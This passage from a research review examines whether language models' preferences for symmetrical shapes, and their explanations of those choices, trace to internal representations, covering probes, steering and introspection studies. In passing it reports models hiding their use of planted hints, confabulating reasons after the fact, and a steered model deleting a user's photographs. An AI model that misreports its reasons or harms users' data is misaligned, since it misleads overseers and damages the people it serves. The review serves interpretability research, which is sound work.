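| The evaluation affects the answer | Change the evaluation and leave the prompt alone | An artificial change may have effects that the model's normal processing doesn't |
| The effect does not run only through the word "symmetrical" and its praise in text | Remove the word's direction and see whether the preference survives | The word and the figure may share a direction |

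People often write admiringly about symmetry, so a model might classify a grid as "symmetrical" and then favour it because of that word's positive associations. The preference would then be for the label, although the grid's shape led the model to apply it.

If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. Good evidence for two or three of them is therefore not enough.

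No published study appears to have tested whether a model's stated preferences about shapes can be traced to its internal representations. The closest work is Bux and colleagues' ranking of jars and chairs by elegance, but it did not involve the models' choices.

An image encoder can contain information about symmetry that a probe trained for another task barely uses. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, probes trained to find objects in photographs scored close to chance on the symmetry images, with 53% for one CLIP encoder and 55% for a DINOv2 encoder. Probes trained on the symmetry images themselves scored 67% and 82%, so the encoders did carry some information about symmetry.

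### Turning choices into a preference vector

The most complete study of a model's preferences is about tasks, not shapes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included everyday requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. A ranking inferred from such choices is a *revealed preference*, not a stated one.

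The researchers summarised the choices by giving each task a number, its *utility* μ, so that

probability of choosing A over B = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a difference in utility into a probability. As an invented example, suppose that writing a poem has a utility of 1, tidying a spreadsheet 0.5 and drafting an insult −1. The model should then choose the poem over the spreadsheet 69% of the time and over the insult 98% of the time. On the same scale, a model that chose symmetrical grids 68% of the time would value them 0.47 above their altered copies.

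Gilg and colleagues then showed each model one task at a time and recorded an activation at the end of the prompt. They fitted a linear probe to predict the task's utility from this activation, and called the probe's direction the *preference vector*. The table shows how strongly the probe's predictions correlated with utilities from a separate round of choices.

| Model | New tasks | Tasks on a topic left out of the fitting |
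|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.94 | 0.87 |

### Evaluation or description

A high correlation doesn't show that the vector represents an evaluation. If a model usually chooses mathematics problems, a probe can predict many of its choices by detecting mathematics. Gilg and colleagues illustrate the difference between description and evaluation with ice cream, which a system could represent as cold or as good.

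To separate the two, they mainly changed what the model preferred and kept the task the same. When they added prompts such as "you adore cheese", the model's choices changed, and so did the probe's scores for tasks about cheese. Across tasks on the targeted subjects, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. In a finer test, they gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about one interest. Of 50 tasks, the one matching that interest had the largest change in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

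They also had the models play characters, or *personas*, including one who enjoys cruelty. Harmful responses scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones on average in Gemma's default persona, but 1.15 higher in the cruel persona. The researchers fitted a second probe to a separate text encoder that read the same conversations. On that probe, harmful responses scored 3.23 lower in the default persona and still 1.01 lower in the cruel one.

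The results on cheese and biographies are good evidence that the vector does more than identify a task's topic. The reversal in the cruel persona is weaker evidence because it occurred only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activation at the end of the response. In Qwen, the difference shrank but did not reverse. The text encoder's score also shifted a lot, so the wording of the conversation probably accounts for part of the change.

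Personas share some of this representation. The cruel persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default persona's, yet the probe fitted to the default persona still predicted them weakly, with a correlation of +0.24. When the researchers instead trained Qwen to be cruel by adjusting its weights, the default persona's probe failed, with a correlation of −0.10. A preference vector for shapes might likewise work for one persona or version of a model and not for another.

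The same method would help distinguish the model's representation of symmetry from its representation of liking. A prompt could tell the model it is a designer who loves irregular patterns. The model's evaluation of a symmetrical grid should then fall, while a probe for symmetry should give the same score as before.

### Steering the vector and removing it

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the preference vector to the activations for one task's tokens and subtracting it from those for the other's. From strong negative to strong positive steering, the share of answers in which Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The steering also worked in six other personas, where the share rose from about 5% to 95% on average. The researchers chose the range of steering strengths after seeing some of the results, but an effect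 this large is unlikely to depend on that choice.

Steering moved the choices by 94 percentage points on Gemma but only 6 on Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate on Qwen. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends each token through only some of its components, which may make a single added direction less effective. Steering fails for many concepts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found that it works better when the activations for the two sides of a contrast are well separated. A researcher who fails to steer a model with a symmetry direction should therefore check that separation before concluding that the model doesn't use symmetry.

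When Gilg and colleagues deleted the preference vector from every token's activation in Gemma, 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same, even at the layer where steering worked best. Deleting a random direction left only 75% to 96% unchanged. The vector can evidently control Gemma's choices without being necessary for them.

They suggest that the model spreads the computation over many directions, so it doesn't need this one, while a random deletion may disturb several that it uses. Their other results partly support this. After deleting the vector, they could fit a new probe that predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but, unlike the original, didn't work on new ones. The model therefore had other information about its choices, much of it specific to a topic.

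An experiment on symmetry could go wrong in the same way, because the model might store the information twice, as in Jiang's example. Deleting a random direction as a control can also change the activations by a very different amount than deleting the symmetry direction, so a researcher should report the size of each change.

These results concern which task a model does, whereas shape tests usually measure what it says it likes. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, also asked Gemma to rate tasks. Steering at the task's tokens had no noticeable effect on the ratings, but steering at the token just before the answer changed them in two of three answer formats. A vector derived from choices can therefore influence stated preferences, though perhaps at a different point in the prompt from where it influences choices.

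### Liking, truth and correctness

A direction in a model's activations that predicts "good" may also predict "true". Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". They took the direction along which the activations varied most. An activation's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's answer.

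Steering along this direction also changed whether the model judged news headlines to be positive or negative. It shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana", so it didn't just favour one answer position. When the model judged claims about alphabetical order, positions along this direction had a correlation of 0.995 with positions along a separate direction for true and false. Lu and colleagues call the direction the *valence-assent axis* because it combines how good something is with whether the model agrees. They found similar axes in all eight models they tested.

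They recorded these activations at the last token before the answer, so the axis may mostly represent that the model is about to respond favourably. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector is similarly ambiguous. They fitted it only to choices between tasks, but on Gemma its average scores for true and false statements were 1.9 standard deviations apart.

A symmetrical grid with one displaced cell can look like a mistake, so a model might score it lower for that reason even if it has no preference for symmetry. To check this, a researcher could include patterns that follow an asymmetrical rule, such as a diagonal staircase, along with copies in which one moved cell breaks the rule. If the model's score drops as much for these copies as it does for broken symmetry, the model is probably responding to the error.

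Lu and colleagues say that the axis's influence on judgements of beauty remains to be tested, but they did test its influence on explanations. When they steered the model towards the false answer that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it sometimes wrote that "i" comes before "h". Its explanation had changed to match the steered answer, which is one reason to be careful with a model's account of why it chose a figure.

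### Beauty and symmetry in photographs

Vision-language models carry information about both symmetry and beauty. In *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) fitted linear probes to five versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, using photographs that people had rated for overall aesthetic quality and for eleven attributes, including symmetry. The table gives the rank correlation between the probes' predictions and people's ratings at the best layer. DINOv3 is an image encoder trained without text.

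| Property | Vision-language models | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 0.28–0.33 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Interesting content | 0.62–0.63 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Overall quality | 0.70–0.73 | 0.64–0.67 |

The probes predicted overall quality much better than symmetry. Few of the photographs had informative symmetry ratings, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a model that can predict whether people will admire a photograph doesn't necessarily have a precise representation of its symmetry. The vision-language models had a clear advantage over DINOv3 on overall quality, but not on symmetry.

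The overall score reflects people's ratings of the photographs, so a probe for it may detect the model's information about human taste. To find the model's own evaluation, a researcher would have to fit the probe to the model's choices, as Gilg and colleagues did. The study also didn't change the activations, so it doesn't show whether the information about symmetry contributes to the information about quality.

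A further experiment suggests that the models leave much of this information unused when they answer. Ryu and Yanaka fitted a separate probe for each of 200 people, using 100 of that person's ratings of artworks. The probes' predictions for other artworks had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with the person's ratings. When the models gave scores in words, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.23. That comparison is unfair because the models had no information about the person, but fine-tuning them on the same 100 ratings didn't help (0.03 to 0.20).

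### Comparing answers with activations

Another approach is to compare the pattern of a model's answers with the pattern of its activations. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) did this for 5,000 nouns and eight models. In one task, the model picked the two words most closely related to a noun from a list of 16. In the other, it listed any five words it associated with the noun. The study measured the similarity between two nouns in behaviour by comparing the responses they drew, and inside the model by comparing the directions of their activations.

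The two kinds of similarity had an average correlation of 0.43 for the forced choices and 0.18 for the free associations. The researchers attribute the difference to how much the answers overlap. With a fixed list, every noun gets compared with every other, whereas free associations are spread over a huge vocabulary. This is a practical reason to have models choose between figures rather than describe what they like.

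But most of the match was not specific to the model. Averaged activations from the other seven models predicted a model's internal similarities with a correlation of 0.74, far better than its own answers did. Adding the model's answers to the other predictors raised R² only from 0.569 to 0.587. If a model's ratings of shapes matched its activations, both might simply reflect associations that all language models learn from text. Schiekiera and colleagues note that their results are correlational and recommend altering the activations to see whether the answers change as predicted.

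### Choosing the layer

All these methods can fail if the researcher looks at the wrong layer. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave several open models short descriptions of colours, musical tones, tastes and emotions. At each layer, they compared the distances between activations with people's judgements of how similar the same items are.

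In Llama-3-8B, the colours formed something like a colour wheel in the early-to-middle layers, but the resemblance faded in later layers. The pattern for taste appeared early and deteriorated quickly, while the pattern for emotions lasted through most of the later layers. A researcher who examined only the last layer would have found the pattern for emotions and might have concluded that the model had no organised representation of colour.

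*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also found that colour activations matched human perception best in a limited range of layers. The match was closer when a description contained a basic colour word than when it was figurative or indirect. Models might likewise represent symmetry more clearly for "square" than for a grid that has no name. If so, results for named shapes may not reliably predict which layers a probe will work in for unnamed shapes, or whether it will work at all.

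The best layer for reading a preference can also differ from the best layer for changing it. In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues' probe was most accurate at layer 32, but steering was most effective at layer 23 and worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. In the project's earlier report, steering with a direction from layer 31 shifted choices by only about 17%. The choice of layer may explain much of the difference in steering results, although the earlier test also used pairs of tasks between which the model was undecided.

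The information also moves between tokens. Gilg and colleagues ran prompts with the two tasks in reverse order and copied the activation at the end of the user's message into the original prompts. Copying it in layers 28 to 34 changed the model's choice more than half the time, but copying it before layer 25 or from layer 35 on had almost no effect. The model seems to first evaluate the tasks at their own tokens, then store its choice at the end of the message.

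The activation at this token partly encodes an option's position. In a smaller set of prompts, copying the activation at all layers changed 84% of choices. Copying it still changed 31% when the receiving prompt contained two entirely different tasks, so the activation evidently carried something like "choose the second option". Researchers who recorded only this token in an experiment on shapes could mistake a position preference for a shape preference.

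Testing each of Gemma's 62 layers at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three false positives on average, even if symmetry had no effect. Choosing the layer with one set of figures and running the experiment on another avoids this problem.

### An experiment on matched grids

With these precautions, a researcher could test the whole chain on the character grids described earlier. She would generate 500 symmetrical grids and a copy of each with one filled cell moved. She would then show the model each grid with its altered copy, labelled A and B, and ask which one it likes more, without mentioning symmetry. Showing every pair in both orders would give 1,000 choices.

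She would find two directions beforehand, using other material. The *symmetry direction* would come from a probe fitted to single grids, shown without any question about which the model likes. The *word direction* would be the average activation for sentences that call buildings, faces or melodies symmetrical, minus the average for sentences that call them asymmetrical.

She would then have the model repeat the choices with each direction removed from the activations at the chosen layer and every later layer, so that the model could not rebuild it. Following Jiang's procedure, she would keep removing directions until no new probe could detect symmetry, and she would remove the same number in the control. The results below are invented.

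| Direction removed | Symmetrical grid chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Symmetry direction | 51% |
| Random direction | 67% |
| Word direction | 52% |

With 1,000 choices, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points. The model therefore had a clear preference for symmetrical grids, and it lost that preference when the symmetry direction was removed. Removing the random direction made no detectable difference, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. To confirm this, the researcher could check that the model still counts the filled cells correctly. She could also add the symmetry direction to the activations for the altered copies, which should make the model choose them more often.

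This would show only that the choice depends on the symmetry direction. To test whether that direction affects the choice through an internal evaluation of the figures, the researcher would need a preference vector fitted to the model's choices among other drawings. Removing the symmetry direction should lower the symmetrical grid's score on this vector. She could then restore the score to its original value without restoring the symmetry direction. If the model went back to choosing the symmetrical grid about 68% of the time, the evaluation would be enough to explain the effect. If it stayed near 51%, symmetry might influence the choice in some other way.

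### Why the result for the word is ambiguous

Removing the direction for the word "symmetrical" reduced the preference to 52%, almost as much as removing the symmetry direction did. One explanation is that the model favours the label "symmetrical" rather than the figure itself, and that removing the word's direction breaks the connection between the two.

The other explanation is that the label plays no part, but its direction is so close to the symmetry direction that removing one removes most of the other. Suppose that a grid's symmetry moves the activation by 1 unit along the symmetry direction, and that later layers read the same direction. Let *c* be the cosine similarity between the two directions. After the word direction is gone, the amount that later layers can still read is

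1 − *c*²

If the preference is proportional to this amount, the original lead of 18 points over chance shrinks to 18 × (1 − *c*²).

| Cosine similarity *c* | Signal left | Predicted choice of the symmetrical grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 64% |
| 0.94 | 0.12 | 52% |

A similarity of 0.94 would therefore produce the observed 52% even if the model never used the word. The percentage alone is consistent with both explanations, so the researcher has to measure *c*. If *c* were 0.1, overlap could not account for the result and the route through the word would be much more plausible, but at 0.94 both explanations would remain possible.

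A model's representations of a shape and of its description quite likely overlap a lot. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that directions found in text can steer the images a model generates, and vice versa. For example, a direction for formal rather than colloquial language also affected the clothing in images. *CLIPSym* (2025), which uses CLIP to find symmetries in pictures, notes that CLIP's training captions contain many shape words, such as "ring" and "ball". Even "icosahedron" occurs in about 1,600 of them. Training on such captions probably leads a model to represent a shape and its description similarly. The overlap would have to be measured separately for a text-only model that reads character grids.

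If the overlap is high, the researcher could steer with only the part of the symmetry direction that is perpendicular to the word's direction. When *c* is 0.94, that part is about a third as long as the whole (√(1 − 0.94²) ≈ 0.34). If steering with it still changed the model's choices, the effect would not come only from the word's direction. If the choices didn't change, that part might just be too weak to affect them.

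The overlap may also mean that the model has a single concept of symmetry, which both the word and the figure activate. In that case, no removal could separate them. Testing whether the model would have the preference if people had never praised symmetry would then require changing the training text. A researcher could train two small models on the same documents, except that one set praises irregular things wherever the other praises symmetrical ones. If the models had opposite preferences between unnamed grids, the praise would be responsible. If both preferred the symmetrical grids, the preference would have to come from something else.

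### Symmetry of the system's own state

The *symmetry theory of valence*, which Michael Johnson introduced in 2016, also connects symmetry with liking. It proposes that if a mathematical object fully described an experience, the object's symmetry would encode the experience's valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it is. The cause of the experience need not be symmetrical. *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2020) gives the example of high-calorie food, which is not symmetrical but triggers a pleasant state that is symmetrical according to the theory. *Symmetry Landscapes of Valenced Experience* (Serna, 2026) proposes measuring something similar in transformers. One measure treats an MLP layer's effect on a given activation as a linear map and calculates how far that map is from preserving angles, with a smaller distance supposedly indicating more pleasure.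 The draft is untested and reports no measurements of valence in a model and no evidence that these quantities track pleasantness. The proposal also wouldn't explain a preference for symmetrical figures, since a layer could preserve angles just as well when the model processes an asymmetrical grid.

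## Whether models can report what drove a choice

A model that picks a symmetrical grid could add "because it is balanced" no matter what caused the choice. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes classic experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. It also describes tests in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

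A model that explains a choice afterward may be making up a reason to fit it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers asked models to secretly choose one of ten options. The models' internal state at that point was identical in every run, so they had not yet chosen, and their later explanations matched whichever option they then named. The models recovered an earlier reason only when the researchers had written both a secret choice and a reason into the context.

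*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a pilot test in which an experimenter told DeepSeek-V3 that it had preferred the response it had rejected. The model detected the error in 99 of 100 cases, which is easy when the earlier answer is still in the conversation. In the remaining case, where its first preference was weak, it accepted the false claim and argued for the rejected response, contradicting its original reasons.

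### Four criteria for an introspective report

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective. A model's explanation of why it picked a shape, such as "I chose it because it is balanced", could fail any of them.

*Accuracy* means that the description is true of the model's internal state. If a model says it chose a grid because the grid is balanced, that description is accurate only if the balance affected the choice, so checking that the grid is balanced is not enough.

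*Grounding* means that the description depends causally on the state it describes. If the model had picked the same grid only because it came first, it should have given a different reason. A model that gives "balanced" as its reason whether it picked the grid for its balance or its position fails this criterion, even though the reason is correct in the first case.

*Internality* rules out descriptions that the model could infer from its own earlier output. For example, a model that has answered "A" can look at grid A again and name an appealing feature, as any other reader could.

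*Metacognitive representation* is the hardest to test. The model has to represent a fact about its own state, such as that balance is swaying its choice, before or while it reports that fact. A representation of balance might only make the word "balanced" more likely, without the model recognising the state as its own. Lindsey claims to have found only indirect evidence of metacognitive representations.

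### Injecting a concept

To test grounding, Lindsey told a model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added a vector for a known concept to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The vector for "bread", for example, was the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread", minus the average for other words.

Another Claude model graded the replies. A reply counted as a hit only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong.

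Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the released Claude models that had gone through the usual training reported an injected thought in 100 trials. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain its correct answers. A correct answer verifies only that the model detected the injection and named the concept. When the model added that a thought seemed "overly intense", it may have been making that up.

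Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns, a group that included "balance". This is encouraging, but far from showing that the model can explain a choice. An injected "balance" is out of place in the conversation, and the model is asked whether it notices anything out of place. Representing balance is normal when a model compares two grids, so to explain its choice, the model would have to recognise that balance drove the choice, not just that it was represented.

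Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found the same ability in open models and traced how it works in Gemma-3-27B. The model used largely different mechanisms, in different layers, to detect an injection and to name the concept. Removing the direction that makes the model refuse requests raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. When a model denies noticing anything, it may therefore be partly because it was trained to deny having thoughts.

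### Stating hidden weights

The experiments most relevant to shape preferences give a model preferences that it could not guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of the same kind, such as two flats for Macbeth. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character always chose the option with the higher weighted sum of attribute values.

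The same rule would work for shapes. Suppose a character gives symmetry a weight of −60 and size a weight of 100, with both attributes on a scale from 0 to 1. A tile with symmetry 1 and size 0.4 scores −60 + 40 = −20. A lopsided tile with symmetry 0.2 and size 0.3 scores −12 + 30 = 18, so the character picks the lopsided one.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They then estimated the weights behind the models' new choices and asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. They asked in separate conversations, so the models could not consult their earlier choices. The models could not rely on common sense either, because a random weight is as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. Consistent with this, the reports of the original models, which had not seen the choices, had correlations of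 only 0.10 and −0.01 with the fine-tuned models' weights.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment on open models and looked inside them. They trained adapters (small sets of added parameters) on Qwen3-32B and compared two stages of training. The table shows how closely the weights behind each model's choices matched the random weights it was trained on, and how closely its reports matched the weights behind its choices.

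| Model | Choices match training | Reports match choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, earlier stage | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B, later stage | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that GPT-4o's reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so they were informative but often wrong. After Plunkett and colleagues trained the two GPT models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Qwen3-32B reached 0.83 without this training. It already chose well at the earlier stage, so it could act on its preferences well before it could report them.

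Atkinson and colleagues removed adapter layers in sequence and found that the later-stage model stored its preferences five or six layers earlier in the network. They suggest that a model can accurately report its preferences once they are stored early enough for its existing verbalization mechanisms to use them. In a further experiment that supports this, Qwen3-14B could not report its preferences when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

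They also estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, using 32 pairs of adapters that differed in whether their reports were accurate. The two patterns of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. Switching on only the parts most important for one task recovered much of the adapter's effect on the other, and this took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the accurate reporters.

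This is good evidence that choices and reports can have a common cause. But the groups' similarity scores overlap, so the method is better at telling groups of models apart than at classifying individual models. If a model with accurate reports has a low score, something other than a common cause might explain its accuracy.

### The case for doubt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results don't establish introspection in a strong sense. They say a report must require *privileged access*, meaning that nobody could produce it from the input alone, and involve *second-order computation*, in which the model represents something about another of its representations. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length would have privileged access and could be very accurate, but it would lack second-order computation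 because it doesn't represent the activation as its own state.

Researchers tested privileged access by having models predict labels computed from the models' own activations. A linear probe that saw only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the models. Success at this task is therefore weak evidence of introspection, although earlier work had treated it as evidence. A model's explanation that it chose a shape "because it is balanced" is also weak evidence, since anyone who can see the grid could say the same.

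In their tests of concept injection, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these trials as injections. When the answer options included manipulation of the prompt, Llama was close to chance and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. The models may therefore have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models this way because they did not have access to those models' activations.

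They accept that the hidden-weight experiments rule out guessing from the input, but object that the models may be retrieving a stored fact. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could teach a model that Macbeth likes low ceilings, just as it might learn that Rome is in Italy. The model could then state the fact without observing any decision. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility themselves.

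The October results only partly answer this objection. If reports came from a separate description of the preferences, choices and reports would probably not depend on the same parts of the adapter. But a single stored fact about Macbeth could influence both. Similarly, a model might store the fact that it generally favours symmetry, pick grid A because it came first, and then give A's balance as the reason. That explanation would be wrong about this choice even though it fits the model's general preference.

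### Gate heads and router heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues reply to part of this case in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026). They injected a concept at one of ten words in a prompt, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not infer the answer from text it had already written. Across six ways of labelling the positions, three open models located the injection 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among the positions. The models correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without an injection.

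The models' reports of position depended heavily on two small groups of attention heads. *Gate heads* in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a position, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer helped determine which position it reported. Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' output from an injection at one position with the router heads' output from an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' injection in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' injection in 3% to 5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal output, the models reported far fewer positions, even when the router heads still carried the location.

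A separate step controls whether the model reports the injected concept, so the concept is not simply leaking into the answer. Zou and colleagues consider this indirect evidence of metacognitive representation. Singh and colleagues could reply that a second stage does not make the mechanism more than a detector.

Zou and colleagues also argue that the models don't respond to just any disturbance, because injecting random directions of the same size produced no more reports than injecting nothing. That result may depend on the test. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into one of nine sentences in half of the trials and a random direction in the other half. OLMo 3 32B picked the right sentence 89.6% of the time, so even if it was right in every concept trial, it must have been right in at least 79% of the random-direction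 trials. It had to pick a sentence, whereas Zou's test allowed the answer "none", so models may carry information about a random disturbance without reporting it when "none" is an option.

The location of a disturbance may also be unusually easy to report. In an untrained version of the same model, a linear probe found the altered sentence 37% of the time, compared with 11% when the labels were shuffled, so the network's design carries some of this information forward even without training. There is no reason to expect the cause of a preference to be as easy to detect.

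### States that move choices without being reported

A model's choice can depend on a state that its text doesn't reveal. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write short passages about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then ran the same text through each model again, steering the model towards a positive or negative state only during the passages about one zone. They turned the steering off before asking the model where it wanted to continue.

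The text was identical in every condition, so only the stored results of processing it could make a difference. In five of seven open models, positive steering made the steered zone more attractive and negative steering made it less attractive, and stronger steering had larger effects. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects in OLMo-2-32B, the model the researchers studied most closely.

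This shows that a choice can have a cause that nobody could find in the prompt. It doesn't show that the model knows the cause, because Berg and Kaiser didn't ask for reasons. One of their controls suggests that the model doesn't treat the state as its own feeling, and that the steering instead makes the zone itself good or bad. When the passages described visits by a person called Maya, steering them shifted the model's own choice by about as much as before, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models.

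In another test, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool to remove steering. It did so on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering and 7% under steering in random directions. In one conversation, it used the tool and said in the same turn that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) steered models with a direction derived from descriptions of pain, then asked them what had changed. The possible answers were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials, but a probe could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly just before the report. The direction also changed the model's choices. When it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction and 16% to 29% under the sadness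 direction.

"Pain" may not be the best name for this direction, since it made the models write words like "guilty" and "worthless" but never words for physical pain. The name can't explain the whole result, because without an extra adapter, Qwen2.5-32B always reported that nothing had changed. After training, the smaller models reported the state correctly on every new task, so the information was available to them, but before training they hadn't been using it to answer the question.

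### How much a spoken reason is worth

The value of "because it is balanced" depends on how often a model says it when balance was not the cause. Suppose that symmetry drives half of a model's choices of symmetrical grids, and that the model gives balance as its reason for 90% of these. If it also gives that reason for 80% of the other choices, hearing it raises the probability that symmetry was the cause only from 50% to

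0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

If the second figure were 20%, the probability would rise to 82%. No published study appears to have measured either figure for shapes. Until someone measures them, an untested explanation should barely change estimates of what drove the choice, although it may suggest what to test.

A researcher could measure both figures by creating choices with known causes. She could fine-tune a model on hidden weights for symmetry, size and number of corners, with some characters preferring lopsided shapes, and then ask the model for the weights in a separate conversation. That would test whether the model can accurately report its general preferences. To test its explanation of a single choice, she could weaken the symmetry information inside the model until it picks the other grid, or picks the same one only because of its position. If the model's explanations are based on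 what drove its choices, it should then stop mentioning balance.

The researcher should also show the grids and the first model's choice to a second model and ask it to guess the reason. If its guesses are as accurate as the first model's explanations, those explanations are not evidence of introspection.
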